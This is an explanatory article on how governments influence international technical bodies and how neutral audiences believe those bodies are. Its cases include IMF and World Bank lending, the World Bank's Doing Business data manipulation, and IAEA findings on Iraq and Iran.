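# Perceived neutrality of international technical bodies and the influence of national governments on them

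## What neutrality means for a technical body, and how governments influence one

International technical bodies are organisations whose influence rests on expertise. Some carry out inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does to check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Others test products, assess the evidence on a disease or on the climate, or write standards that let equipment from different countries work together. Few can force a government to act, so they depend on expert authority, which is the willingness of others to accept a body's judgement because of what it knows. A government that distrusts its neighbours will want to know whether the body favours any of them before accepting its judgement.

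Governments also fund these bodies, sit on their boards, supply their staff and control the sites that inspectors visit, so the suspicion that they influence findings is rarely absurd. But whether a government actually steers a body is a separate question from whether a given audience believes it does. An audience may trust a finding that a government quietly shaped, or dismiss as rigged one that no government influenced.

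### Four words that are easy to confuse

Scholars use "neutrality" to mean either impartiality or objectivity, and *The heart of bureaucratic power* (Liese, Herold and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two. An impartial body sets its own interests aside and treats all actors equally, so that its advice does not align with the preferences of particular governments. An objective body follows scientific rationality, basing its advice on evidence and general rules rather than ideology. *Birds of a feather* (Heinzel, Richter and colleagues, 2020) defines impartiality a little more narrowly, as not siding with the interests of certain member states. Governments usually mean impartiality in this sense when they argue over whether a body is neutral, so "neutrality" and "impartiality" can be used interchangeably, while objectivity is treated separately.

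A technical body is independent if governments cannot instruct it. The detailed rules on its funding, appointments and tenure secure this independence.

A technical body can be independent of governments and still be partial. An imaginary laboratory that tests grain shipments for a mould toxin on behalf of forty countries illustrates this. It is independent because a fixed levy on the grain trade pays for it, its director serves a single seven-year term, and no government may give it orders. But most of its chemists come from one large exporting country. They tend to retest a borderline sample from home, but they fail one from a rival exporter without a retest, although no government has asked them to do this.

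If the chemists instead gave every borderline sample a second test, the laboratory would be impartial, because it would treat every exporter the same way. It would still not be objective if they based the permitted level of toxin on their belief that regulators should not interfere with trade, rather than on toxicology.

A technical body can also lose its independence and remain impartial. This would happen if one government gained the power to give the laboratory orders and used it once, to make the chemists test samples without knowing where they came from. The laboratory would no longer be independent, but its results would be, if anything, fairer.

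Perceived neutrality is a particular audience's belief that the body is impartial, whether or not it is. An importer who has seen only the staff list may still think that the laboratory favours the large exporter long after the chemists have stopped favouring it. Another importer may never have thought so. Heinzel and colleagues found that audiences differ in this way over real organisations when they surveyed senior civil servants in more than 100 countries.

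Outsiders often treat independence and impartiality as the same thing because independence is easier to check. Anyone can read a technical body's statute to see how long its director serves, but outsiders can't watch a chemist decide whether to rerun a test. They therefore infer impartiality from formal independence. This inference will sometimes be wrong, since an independent body can be biased and a body without formal independence can be impartial.

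### Secretariat, governing board and the channels between them

Most international technical bodies have a secretariat, made up of the permanent staff and its head, and a governing board, where representatives of the member states make decisions, usually by vote. The two owe loyalty to different people. Since the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations between the world wars, founders have intended secretariats to serve all members without favouring narrower national interests. The founding treaty of the World Bank, which lends to governments for development, makes this a legal duty. Heinzel and colleagues quote its requirement that the president, officers and staff owe their duty entirely to the Bank and that member states refrain from trying to influence them. The treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, has almost the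 same wording.

Board members are not expected to be neutral, because their job is to speak for their governments. A board vote that splits along alliance lines is therefore ordinary politics, whereas it would be much worse for a foreign ministry to dictate a sentence in an inspector's report. In practice, the board and the staff are less separate than this suggests. The secretariat gathers evidence and drafts reports, while the board approves the budget, has a say in who leads the staff, and decides what to do about the findings. A state that loses a vote because of a staff report has an incentive to blame the staff. It usually complains of politicisation, meaning that political aims have displaced technical judgement. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the complaint concerns the board or the staff.

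Governments can reach the work of a technical body through at least eight channels:

- Member states pay general dues, and some add earmarked funding, which a donor gives for purposes of its own choosing and can stop giving.
- Votes on the governing board settle budgets and programmes, and at the World Bank and the IMF the largest shareholders have the most votes.
- Governments put forward and bargain over candidates for senior posts, and at those two lenders Americans and Europeans have an informal agreement to share the top jobs.
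- Seconded staff work for the body while a ministry or laboratory at home still employs them and expects them back.
- States write the mandate, which fixes the questions that the experts may ask and the ones they must leave alone.
- Where governments approve texts before publication, their delegates can soften a sentence or strike it out.
- Inspectors and testers see only the sites, samples and data to which someone gives them access.
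- Withdrawal, or a believable threat of it, takes away a member's money, cooperation and data together.

Most of these channels are lawful, and many are unavoidable because states have to fund the body and its experts have to come from some country. The existence of a channel is therefore weak evidence of influence. Stronger evidence would show that a finding, an appointment or a standard came out differently because a government used the channel. But staff lists and donor tables are often public and telephone calls are not, so audiences will tend to judge by the channels they can see. A government that pays a large share of the budget and never interferes may look worse than one that pays little but has private access to the director.

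### Why states give up control, and how much

States create international bodies they cannot simply command, even though keeping control would seem to serve them better. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, start from the idea that states use such organisations to achieve their own ends. They identify centralisation and independence as the properties that make these organisations useful.

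Independence is most of what makes a technical body useful, because it makes the body's findings credible. If two rival states have agreed to destroy a class of weapon and one accuses the other of cheating, third countries learn very little, because the accuser would gain from the accusation whether or not it was true. They learn just as little from the denial. They will take the same accusation seriously if it comes from an inspector with no stake in the quarrel. Each rival gives up some control over what the inspector reports in exchange for having an inspector whom other countries believe.

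Open control therefore defeats its own purpose, because if everyone knows that a state steers the inspector, the inspector's findings are no more credible than the state's own. But a government that steers the inspector secretly gets both the verdict it wants and the credibility of a neutral witness, for as long as the secret lasts. So the credibility that makes delegation worthwhile also tempts governments to control the inspector secretly, and other members know this.

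In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore argue that explanations based on the purposes of states miss much of what happens. Such explanations treat organisations as machinery that states operate. They argue that detailed studies of organisations, from the European Union to United Nations peacekeeping, do not support this view, and that staff have their own agendas. Economists' models of delegation allow for an agent with its own preferences, but the modeller must specify those preferences in advance, and theories about states offer no basis for doing so.

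Barnett and Finnemore draw on the sociologist Max Weber to explain how staff have the power to pursue an agenda when states hold the money and the votes. Modern people submit more readily to rules and offices than to persons, and an official who applies a rule seems not to be exercising power at all. Officials also know things that politicians do not. Both sources of authority work by making the organisation look unpolitical. Its power, they write, lies in presenting itself as "impersonal, technocratic, and neutral", and in others accepting that presentation. United Nations peacekeepers, for example, describe themselves as neutral agents who merely carry out Security Council resolutions, and officials work hard to avoid looking like the instrument of any great power. The World Bank's experts gave it more say over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest.

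Weber himself suspected that the unpolitical character of bureaucracy could be a myth, and that cultural values lay behind its technical purpose. Staff at the United Nations refugee agency, for example, apply a technical-sounding definition of who counts as a refugee, with enormous consequences for the people concerned. Barnett and Finnemore argue that classifying people is already a way of exercising power over them, and that the agency has made life-and-death decisions without consulting the refugees. Staff can tilt an outcome through their training and habits, as the chemists did with the grain, without any government directing them.

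Later fieldwork fits the argument. In *Why international organisations (apparently) hate politics*, Louis and Maertens describe officials at the International Labour Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme repeatedly insisting that they "don't do politics". Yet the first organisation negotiates labour standards, and the second exists to protect the environment and made some very political recommendations in its supposedly neutral assessments. The officials may well believe what they say. But their authority depends on the claim, or they think it does (a survey by Liese and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it does), so they would make the claim whether or not they believed it, and it is weak evidence that their organisations are neutral.

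Barnett and Finnemore point out that an organisation that collects information from its members, as an inspectorate does, narrows the gap in knowledge between states but creates a new one between the states and itself. The new gap matters mainly if the staff have aims of their own, because members then have to worry about whether they can trust the inspector instead of whether they can trust each other. That is probably still an improvement in most cases.

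*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) is about which governments get their way, and when. Stone distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power is the votes, vetoes and committee seats that the rules assign. Informal power is the ability to get a result by going outside the normal channels, for instance by lobbying the head of the organisation or shaping its agenda, and using it has drawbacks. A state has structural power if it has an attractive alternative to the organisation and taking that alternative would hurt the other members. The state need not take it, because everyone bargains knowing that it could.

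Stone derives a kind of trade over time from this. A state with good alternatives cannot credibly promise to obey rules that would do it serious harm. Weaker states can make that promise, because going back on it would be less attractive for them. So the powerful state gets temporary control when a matter affects it strongly, and in ordinary times the weaker states get a larger share of the formal control than their capabilities would otherwise give them. Hardly anyone spells this bargain out, and it holds only within limits. Meddling has to do the powerful state enough harm, mostly through bad publicity, to keep it from becoming routine, but if the harm is too great the state may disengage and leave everyone else with a less useful organisation. The weaker members will put up with interference only while membership is better for them than leaving.

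An organisation's design affects how easily governments can influence it. Influence is easier where the head of the staff has wide discretion than where judges decide, because judges must justify their rulings by legal reasoning and any approach to them looks improper. By the same logic, a technical body that has to publish its methods and data ought to be harder to influence than one that delivers only a verdict, although Stone does not discuss inspectorates here.

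Stone is blunter in his earlier book, *Controlling Institutions*. He writes that the independence of international organisations and their legitimacy (the belief that they have the right to exercise their authority) are "always provisional" because they exist among states of very unequal power. An organisation that strays too far from American wishes may be ignored, as the United Nations Security Council was when it failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, but one that follows them too closely loses legitimacy with everyone else. Leaders of weak states sometimes add to the problem by asking Washington to intervene on their behalf and making political concessions in return, which leaves the organisation less credible to third parties.

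Scholars disagree about how much of this is due to power. The 2013 article introduces a collection of studies, and one contributor, Kleine, disputes the importance of state power in her case, law-making in the European Union. As Stone reports her argument, governments there depart from the written voting procedure to accommodate one another's domestic political difficulties while discouraging unjustified special pleading. On this view, an informal practice can serve the whole membership. Her argument is a good reason not to assume that every informal arrangement reflects a great power's influence, though the European Union's members are much more closely integrated than those of most technical bodies.

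The three accounts disagree mainly about what independence is. Abbott and Snidal treat it as a feature that states want and make sacrifices for. Barnett and Finnemore think that states get more of it than they intended, and Stone thinks that powerful states can suspend it. All three could be true of one organisation at different times. But if Stone is right, it is hard to judge a body by its record. An inspectorate may handle ninety-nine routine files fairly and still give way on the hundredth, in which a powerful member has a vital interest. A suspicious government can therefore accept that the whole record is fair and still doubt that the body would be fair in such a case.

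### What suspicion does to a finding

A small calculation shows roughly how much the suspicion should matter to someone reading the finding. Suppose a reader thinks it as likely as not that a state has breached an agreement, and the inspector reports a breach in 90% of the cases where there is one and 10% of the cases where there is none. In 200 such cases, half of them real breaches, a neutral inspector correctly reports 90 breaches and wrongly accuses 10 innocent states. Ninety of its 100 accusations are true, so an accusation raises the reader's belief in a breach from 50% to 90%. By the same count, a finding of no breach lowers it to 10%.

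Now the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a hostile government steers the inspector, and assumes that a steered inspector always reports a breach. In 100 of the 200 cases the inspector is steered and makes 100 accusations, of which 50 happen to be true. In the other 100 the inspector is honest and makes 45 true accusations and 5 false ones. In total, 95 of the 150 accusations are true, so the same report now raises the reader's belief in a breach to only about 63%.

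A steered inspector never clears anybody, however. Every finding of no breach must come from the honest half, where 45 such findings are right and 5 are wrong. Belief falls to 10%, exactly as it did when the reader had no suspicion at all. The pattern holds at other levels of suspicion:

| Reader's probability that a government steers the inspector towards reporting a breach | Belief in a breach after a report of one | Belief in a breach after a finding of none |
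|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 83% | 10% |
| 25% | 74% | 10% |
| 50% | 63% | 10% |
| 90% | 52% | 10% |

So people who suspect a body of bias discount only the findings that fit that bias. Game theorists who model communication similarly find that when everyone knows which way an adviser leans, people are persuaded by advice that goes the other way.

A reader who instead doubts the inspector's competence gives less weight to both findings. If the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the inspector is flipping a coin, a report of a breach raises belief in a breach to 70%, and a report of no breach lowers it only to 30%. This difference offers a rough way to tell doubts about competence from doubts about impartiality. A government that dismisses a body's accusations but cites its clearances is either acting as though it doubts the body's impartiality or just being opportunistic,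 and the arithmetic cannot distinguish between the two.

Audiences with opposite suspicions can also end up disagreeing more after seeing the same evidence. A second reader might also begin at 50%, but suspect that the accused state's friends steer the inspector towards clearing that state. A report of a breach raises this reader's estimate to 90% and the first reader's to 63%. A finding of no breach lowers them to 37% and 10%. Either way, the two readers start in agreement and end up 27 points apart, even though both have moved in the same direction.

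A report of a breach also makes the suspicious reader trust the inspector less. Of the 150 accusations in that reader's count, 100 come from the steered half, so the report raises the probability of steering from 50% to 67%. A body that delivers the verdict its critics predicted will therefore look more biased afterwards, even if it is honest. These calculations depend only on what the reader believes, not on whether anyone actually steers the inspector. If the inspector is honest, the suspicious reader trusts a sound report too little. If a government steers the inspector and the reader doesn't suspect it, the reader raises the probability of a breach from 50% to 90%, when it should have stayed at 50% because the report contains no information.

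The calculation is weak in assuming that a steered inspector always accuses. A cleverer government would let the body clear the accused state occasionally so that it looks neutral. If a steered inspector clears the state one time in five regardless of the facts, a report of a breach raises the suspicious reader's belief in a breach to about 65%, and a finding of no breach lowers it to about 21% instead of 10%. Clearances then also lose some of their value, though less than accusations do.

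## The IMF and the World Bank

Researchers have measured both how much national governments influence the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and how impartial officials believe the two institutions are, and the results match poorly. Borrowers friendly with the United States get easier treatment than others, yet senior officials more often call the institutions impartial than biased. The officials' views seem to depend less on who gains from the lending than on whether they agree with the economics behind it.

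Much of the power of the IMF and the World Bank comes from technical work. Their staff forecast growth and decide which reforms a borrower must make to receive a loan. Until 2021 the World Bank also ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business, and the pressure on that ranking is unusually well documented.

### Votes and top posts

The treaties that require staff to answer only to the institution also give the richest members the most votes, since voting shares roughly follow the size of each economy. The United States held 16.05% of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm in April 2026, according to the Bank's page of voting figures, *United States*. Its share at the IMF was 16.50% in 2024, according to the IMF's table.

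The United States cannot block an ordinary IMF loan alone, because approval needs only a simple majority. But some major decisions need 85% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, and the United States is the only member with enough votes (more than 15%) to veto them alone. A proposed increase in the subscriptions that members pay to the IMF would preserve this veto, which the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* lists as one of the proposal's advantages for Americans. People who already think that the United States controls the IMF are unlikely to find this reassuring.

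Custom rather than treaty determines who holds the top posts. Americans have always held the World Bank's presidency and the second-highest post at the IMF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), a briefing for the United States Congress. Since 2011 a Chinese citizen has held one of the IMF's deputy posts, and since 2024 another has been the World Bank's chief administrative officer.

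China's share of votes is still far smaller than its share of world output, which rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024. The gap is now the largest of any member. The United States also has a smaller share of votes than of output, but it chose to let its share of votes fall so that new members could join and it could pay in less, while keeping enough votes for the veto.

The IMF's board of 25 directors relies largely on papers that management and staff prepare, so most of what a borrower experiences begins with the staff. If powerful members influence that work, their influence should be visible in the loans.

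### How friends of the United States fare

American allies may borrow more simply because they are larger or in deeper trouble, so researchers need to separate a country's political value from its economic condition. One way is to use the United Nations Security Council, where ten of the fifteen members hold temporary two-year seats. A poor country's vote becomes valuable to Washington when it takes a seat and loses that value when it leaves, while its economy may hardly have changed.

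Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, among others, found that developing countries get larger loans from the IMF and larger commitments from the World Bank while they hold a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. *Limits of Expertise* (2026), which summarises this research, also cites studies that found the World Bank lent more to countries aligned with the United States and paid the money out faster.

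Heinzel and colleagues list similar findings for other stages of lending. Stone and others found that political closeness to major donors affected how many conditions a borrower faced, and Stone found that it also affected how strictly the IMF enforced them. Dreher and co-authors found that economic forecasts were more optimistic for favoured countries. This favour is hard to spot, and it can make a weak lending programme look sound. Most of the studies concern the United States, though a few find that countries friendly with Germany, France and Britain also benefit. Case studies also found that Washington got the World Bank to dismiss important staff, and that the IMF was lenient with Egypt's pro-Western government around 1990.

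This is good evidence that the lending is biased, but it consists mostly of averages, so it cannot show that a particular loan was a favour or that an American official asked for it. Staff who know what their largest shareholder wants may act on it without being asked.

### What senior officials believe

Heinzel and colleagues examined whether the officials who deal with the two institutions see them as partial. In 2016 they sorted the members of the United Nations into 18 groups by region and income and sampled 121 countries from these groups. They then wrote to the 454 civil servants in charge of monetary policy, banking regulation, tax policy or debt management in those countries, and received 169 replies. Each official could judge both institutions, which left 290 judgements after excluding 48 answers of "don't know" or "prefer not to say".

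Officials rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far their unit agreed that a secretariat's work in its field was "biased towards the interests of specific countries". About 35% judged the World Bank biased and 30% the IMF. Around 43% of all judgements counted as "impartial", and the rest fell between biased and impartial. Officials trusted the secretariats most on monetary policy and least on banking regulation.

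The article counts answers of 5, 6 and 7 as "impartial", but on the scale it describes, those answers would mean agreeing that the secretariat was biased. The researchers probably reversed the scale before counting, since the published percentages are consistent with each other only if they did.

Officials' answers differ more between countries than they should if officials judged the institutions by their rules, which are the same for everyone. Heinzel and colleagues attribute the differences to "selective awareness". They argue that people who gain from a bias are less likely to notice it, much as psychologists have found that privileged racial groups underestimate their own advantages. People may also overlook a bias if its results seem like common sense to them.

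The researchers drew four predictions from this. Officials should be readier to call the institutions impartial if:

- their country has many votes for the size of its economy;
- it has many nationals on the staff for the size of its population;
- it votes like the United States in the United Nations General Assembly;
- it shares the institutions' economic ideas, which are broadly in favour of free markets.

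They measured shared ideas in three ways. They asked officials how well the institutions' advice fitted national policy. They took each country's score for free-market policy from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. They also looked up which officials had a graduate degree from an American economics department, though they could find this information for only about a third.

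All three measures were associated with more trust. The results are odds ratios, which multiply the odds that an official calls an institution impartial. The third column converts them into approximate percentages for an official who starts at the average of 43%.

| Sign of shared economic ideas | Odds ratio | 43% becomes | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step up on a 7-point scale of how well the advice fits national policy | 1.42 | 52% | 241 |
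| One step up on a 5-point scale of free-market policy | 1.80 | 58% | 263 |
| Graduate degree from an American economics department | 3.73 | 74% | 99 |

The last result is the most striking, but it is also the least certain because it rests on so few judgements. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9, which would mean no benefit, to more than 15.

The other three predictions had much less support. Votes made no significant difference in any of the three models, while staffing and alignment with the United States each mattered in only one. The alignment result is also hard to interpret. The article describes its measure as the distance between a country's voting record and the American one, and higher values went with more trust. If that description is right, officials from countries that voted less like the United States were more trusting, which is the opposite of the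 prediction. A recent history of loan conditions did not reliably make officials more suspicious either.

Heinzel and colleagues fairly conclude that only shared ideas have substantial support, but the evidence against the other explanations is weaker than this suggests. In the first model, by a rough calculation from the published figures, a typical difference between countries in staffing was associated with a larger change in the odds than a typical difference in policy fit. The staffing effect faded when the researchers used the other measures of ideas. The test of votes compares a country's votes with its economic output, so it treats the United States as underrepresented even though it has a veto.

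### Whether "impartial" just means "agrees with us"

A more cynical reading of the survey needs no theory of awareness. Perhaps officials call an adviser impartial when they like the advice.

The question about policy fit is the most vulnerable to this objection, because the same person answered both questions at the same time. An official who already trusts the IMF may well describe its advice as a good fit, and Heinzel and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out. The other two measures help with this problem, because an opinion in 2016 cannot have caused a degree taken years earlier, and the Heritage Foundation's measure does not rely on the officials' answers. But an economist with an American degree might both like the advice and fail to notice a slant in it, and neither measure can separate the two.

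The best evidence that officials don't simply reward agreement comes from comparing finance ministries with central banks. Each step up in policy fit multiplied the odds of trust by 2.57 among finance ministry officials, but by only 1.05 among central bankers. Heinzel and colleagues suggest that central bankers treat a dispute over economics as an academic one, while finance ministry officials are quicker to suspect politics. However, the samples are small, and central bankers from free-market countries were still somewhat more trusting than others. Agreement probably explains a good deal of the trust, but how much depends on whether officials are used to seeing economic policy as political.

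The part of the theory about self-interest looks weaker, because some officials who benefit from the IMF's bias are aware of it. Heinzel and colleagues themselves cite Stone's earlier finding that officials in strategically important countries know the IMF has trouble enforcing conditions on them, and so carry out reforms less diligently.

If shared ideas do shape trust, officials who share the IMF's outlook may miss real favouritism, and those who reject it may blame the US government for advice that any orthodox economist would have given. The survey cannot show how often either mistake happens, because its questions covered the institutions' work in general and not particular loans. A better test would be to give officials the same advice and vary only which country gained from it.

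### The economists who write the conditions

Later research shows that a borrower can get slanted advice even when no government has asked for it. *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis, 2024) examines the IMF's mission chiefs, who each lead its work on a single country and draft the conditions for its loans. The board formally approves these conditions but rarely rewrites them. The study covers 835 mission chiefs between 1980 and 2016 and classifies 15,790 loan conditions by whether they cut spending, raised taxes or extended markets.

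Mission chiefs usually move to a new country after two or three years, which allowed Lang and colleagues to separate a chief's influence from the country's circumstances. One chief, for example, worked on Jamaica, then Chile, then Argentina. To predict the conditions for Argentina, they used only that chief's record in the other two countries, after adjusting for how the IMF usually treated each country and for the trend at the time. The method would fail if the IMF sent the chiefs who most favoured privatisation to the countries with the most to privatise, but they found that neither a country's economy nor its politics predicted the leanings of its next chief.

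A mission chief who had been one standard deviation more demanding than usual in other countries set about 6% more conditions in the current one, or roughly two extra. Chiefs who had favoured tax increases to the same degree set 12.7% more conditions of that kind, and those who had favoured markets set 5.3% more market-opening conditions. The chief made no detectable difference to spending limits, perhaps because more than three-quarters of IMF programmes include them.

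These averages are modest, but a change of chief can look dramatic to the borrower. Haiti's 2006 programme contained no market-opening conditions. A new chief arrived in 2007 and immediately added five, on privatising the port, an industrial park, the telephone company and a state bank. That chief left in 2008, when the programme contained one such condition, and by 2009 there were none.

Education seems to play a part. Chiefs from coastal American universities such as Harvard, where economists tend to accept a larger role for government, asked for fewer spending limits and fewer market reforms. Graduates of free-market departments, including Chicago, wrote programmes much like the IMF's average, so the results do not support the claim in the article's introduction that training there makes chiefs more likely to demand such limits and reforms. It is also impossible to tell whether the universities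 shaped these economists or attracted people who already thought that way.

Lang and colleagues also argue that personal views matter only where powerful states have little at stake. They split the borrowing countries into two halves by how often each voted with the United States at the United Nations. The chief's leanings had a clear effect in the half that voted with it less often and no statistically significant effect in the other half. This fits Stone's idea that powerful members take control only when a matter affects them strongly. But the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance, so the result is suggestive at best.

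A mission chief who urges privatisation on every borrower is not objective but may still be impartial. However, a Haitian official who saw five new demands in 2007 could easily have suspected that the American government was behind them, even though the only cause may have been the arrival of a different economist.

### The Doing Business affair

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries on business regulation, and governments cared a great deal about the ranking. In June 2020 Bank staff reported internally that someone had tampered with the data, and the Bank later hired the American law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones et al., 2021), is based on a review of about 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

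The investigators' account begins in 2017, when the Bank's leaders were trying to persuade its members to contribute more capital. China was an important contributor and was uneasy about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares. China had ranked 78th in the previous edition, and its officials complained repeatedly that the ranking ignored their reforms. Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, told them that the method might need updating but that they should concentrate on further reform. He told the investigators that he gave the same reply to every country that complained.

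On 16 October 2017 the *Doing Business* team approved the final report for printing, with China in 85th place. The next day Kim's aides met the managers responsible and asked how to improve China's position. In a simulation, adding Hong Kong's data lifted it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over on 18 October and ruled out including Hong Kong for political reasons. Someone then suggested using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of an average of the two, but that would have raised other countries' rankings too.

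A few managers then looked for individual data points that they could change with some justification. They picked three, which concerned the time and steps needed to start a business, the legal rights of lenders and borrowers, and the payment of taxes. For legal rights, they gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had a similar law, so the change affected only China's score. Together, the three changes raised that score by nearly a point and returned China to 78th place, so the published report showed no change in its rank.

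The changes to the 2020 edition had other causes. Jordan was due to rank first among the most improved countries, with Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, who had helped to found the index and by then directed the Bank department behind it, wanted Jordan moved down. According to one manager, he thought the report would lack credibility if a country in economic and social difficulty came first. An employee he sent to check Jordan's reforms confirmed that the data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score until it overtook Jordan. One of the changes also altered the data, but not the ranking, of the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system. The Bank also found improper changes to Azerbaijan's data.

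Djankov told the investigators that the push for Saudi Arabia came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, so the Bank was assessing its own client. After the country's disappointing result in the previous edition, Bank staff had worked to include *Doing Business* in the advisory contracts. The investigators found no evidence that the president's office or the board took part in the changes for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates.

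Responsibility for the changes to the Chinese data remains in dispute. The investigators concluded that Kim's office and Georgieva had pressed staff to make them, the Press Herald reported. Georgieva, who by then led the IMF, replied that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", according to the news report *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021). The IMF's board reviewed the matter that October and kept her in her post, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The case against Kim rests partly on inference, since the investigators wrote only that his aides were "presumably" acting on his instructions. Djankov said he had no memory of the email in which he praised the changes and approved publication. The senior director of the research department admitted that managers had made "judgment calls" to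 suit geopolitical considerations, and said Georgieva thanked him afterward for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

China's role is just as open to interpretation. Machen and colleagues state that they do not mean to imply improper conduct by Chinese officials, who had a legitimate interest in China's ranking. The Congressional Research Service lists the episode among reports of Chinese pressure on the Bank and warns that such actions may affect the institutions' impartiality. Both descriptions fit the known facts. Chinese officials, like those of other governments, complained often and at a high level, but the investigators do not report that any of them asked for false data. They had little need to ask, because the Bank's leaders wanted China's support for the capital increase and could guess that a fall to 85th place might jeopardize it. This gave China influence despite its small share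 of the votes.

The Bank first tried to save the index. In December 2020 the World Bank (2020) published corrections for the four countries and the findings of an internal audit, and said that the next edition would appear within months. But on 16 September 2021, the day it released the WilmerHale report, the World Bank (2021) discontinued *Doing Business*, saying that trust in its research was "vital". Paul Romer, the economist who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the affair bore out his earlier concern that the rankings were easy to manipulate.

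The Bank promised a new approach to assessing the business climate and launched Business Ready in 2024. The history of the old index suggests that its successor needs more safeguards than published data. Publishing the data would let outsiders recalculate a ranking, but it would not have exposed the changes of 2017, because each altered answer was defensible on its own. Managers made those changes by unlocking the data tables after the team had approved the report. A public record of every change made after approval, with the reason and the name of the person who requested it, would have been much harder to evade. The Bank would also need to separate the people who rank a country from those who sell it advice or ask it for capital.

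## The International Atomic Energy Agency, Iraq and Iran

Iran accuses the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of helping to prepare a war. This is a much graver charge than the one against managers at the World Bank, but there is far less public evidence that any government changed the Agency's findings. World Bank investigators could list which figures managers had altered and on which days. The dispute over the IAEA is mostly about how governments used findings that were probably sound. In 2003, by contrast, the Agency told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States, which believed otherwise, invaded within two weeks.

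### How a finding reaches the Security Council

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring the material, reviewing camera footage and seals, and wiping surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles. If a cloth from an undeclared site carries traces of uranium, the matter can pass through five stages:

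1. Laboratories analyse the sample, and the Agency's staff ask the government where the uranium came from and where it is now.
2. The Director General, who heads the secretariat, reports to the Board of Governors on what the inspectors found and whether the government's explanation is credible.
3. The Board, where 35 member states sit, may decide by simple majority, with no vetoes, that the country is in "non-compliance" with its agreement.
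4. The Board reports the country to the Security Council. For Iran this took another resolution, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.
5. The Security Council may make demands or impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members uses its veto.

Experts do the work up to the Director General's report, and diplomats handle what follows. However, the Board can request a report on a subject it chooses, and the Director General decides how strongly to word it. The standard safeguards agreement lets the Board refer a country to the Security Council when the Agency cannot verify that the country has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. A country can therefore be referred without proof that it diverted any material.

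The secretariat may assess whether a country is meeting its obligations, but it cannot enforce them and has no mandate to restrain a country at war, according to *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* (2025), by Darya Dolzikova, a nuclear policy researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the British defence think tank that published it. Iran has nonetheless criticised Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who has led the Agency since 2019, for failing to take "preventive and deterrent measures" over attacks on its nuclear sites.

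### Iraq in 2003

The Agency's reputation in Washington was already poor when inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. Iraq had worked secretly on a nuclear bomb in the 1980s while under safeguards, and inspectors discovered the extent of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War. Dolzikova writes that this failure, along with the difficulties inspectors met in Iraq in the 1990s, damaged the Agency's credibility with the American government.

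On 7 March 2003, after about three months of inspections, Mohamed ElBaradei, the Agency's Director General and an Egyptian lawyer, told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also rejected two claims used to argue for war. He said that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets, not centrifuges for enriching uranium, and that the documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Nine days later, Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the Agency had consistently underestimated Iraq.

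ElBaradei was right. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it.

Cheney presented his objection as one about competence. Unlike the coin-flipping inspector in the earlier calculation, an inspector who misses hidden programmes but never invents one is believable when accusing a country and much less so when clearing it. Washington therefore had some reason to discount a clearance, but much less reason to disregard what ElBaradei said about the tubes and the Niger documents, because neither point depended on whether inspectors had searched every building in Iraq. Some of the American government's own experts already agreed with him about the tubes.

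ElBaradei kept his job despite his defiance. The United States opposed a third term for him in 2005 but found little support and gave way, and he and the Agency shared the Nobel Peace Prize later that year. That the Agency's most powerful member tried and failed to replace its head is good evidence of independence, at least in that period. But his independence had no effect on the decision to invade Iraq.

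### The report of May 2025 and the vote on 12 June

The Iranian case began when inspectors found uranium particles at several undeclared sites. Iran has failed since 2019 to give "technically credible answers" about where the material came from and where it is now, according to WTOP News' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Western officials suspect the traces are further evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003. Iran says its nuclear work has always been peaceful.

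The Board had asked for a report on these questions, and Grossi delivered it at the end of May 2025. In Dolzikova's account, it reviewed doubts about Iran's past activities, discrepancies in its accounts of nuclear material, and its repeated failure to explain either. The report called some of Iran's behaviour "contrary to its obligations" but did not find Iran non-compliant. It also stated that the Agency had no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear programme. A careful reader would have concluded that Iran had hidden things in the past and was still evading questions about them, but the report, on this account, did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

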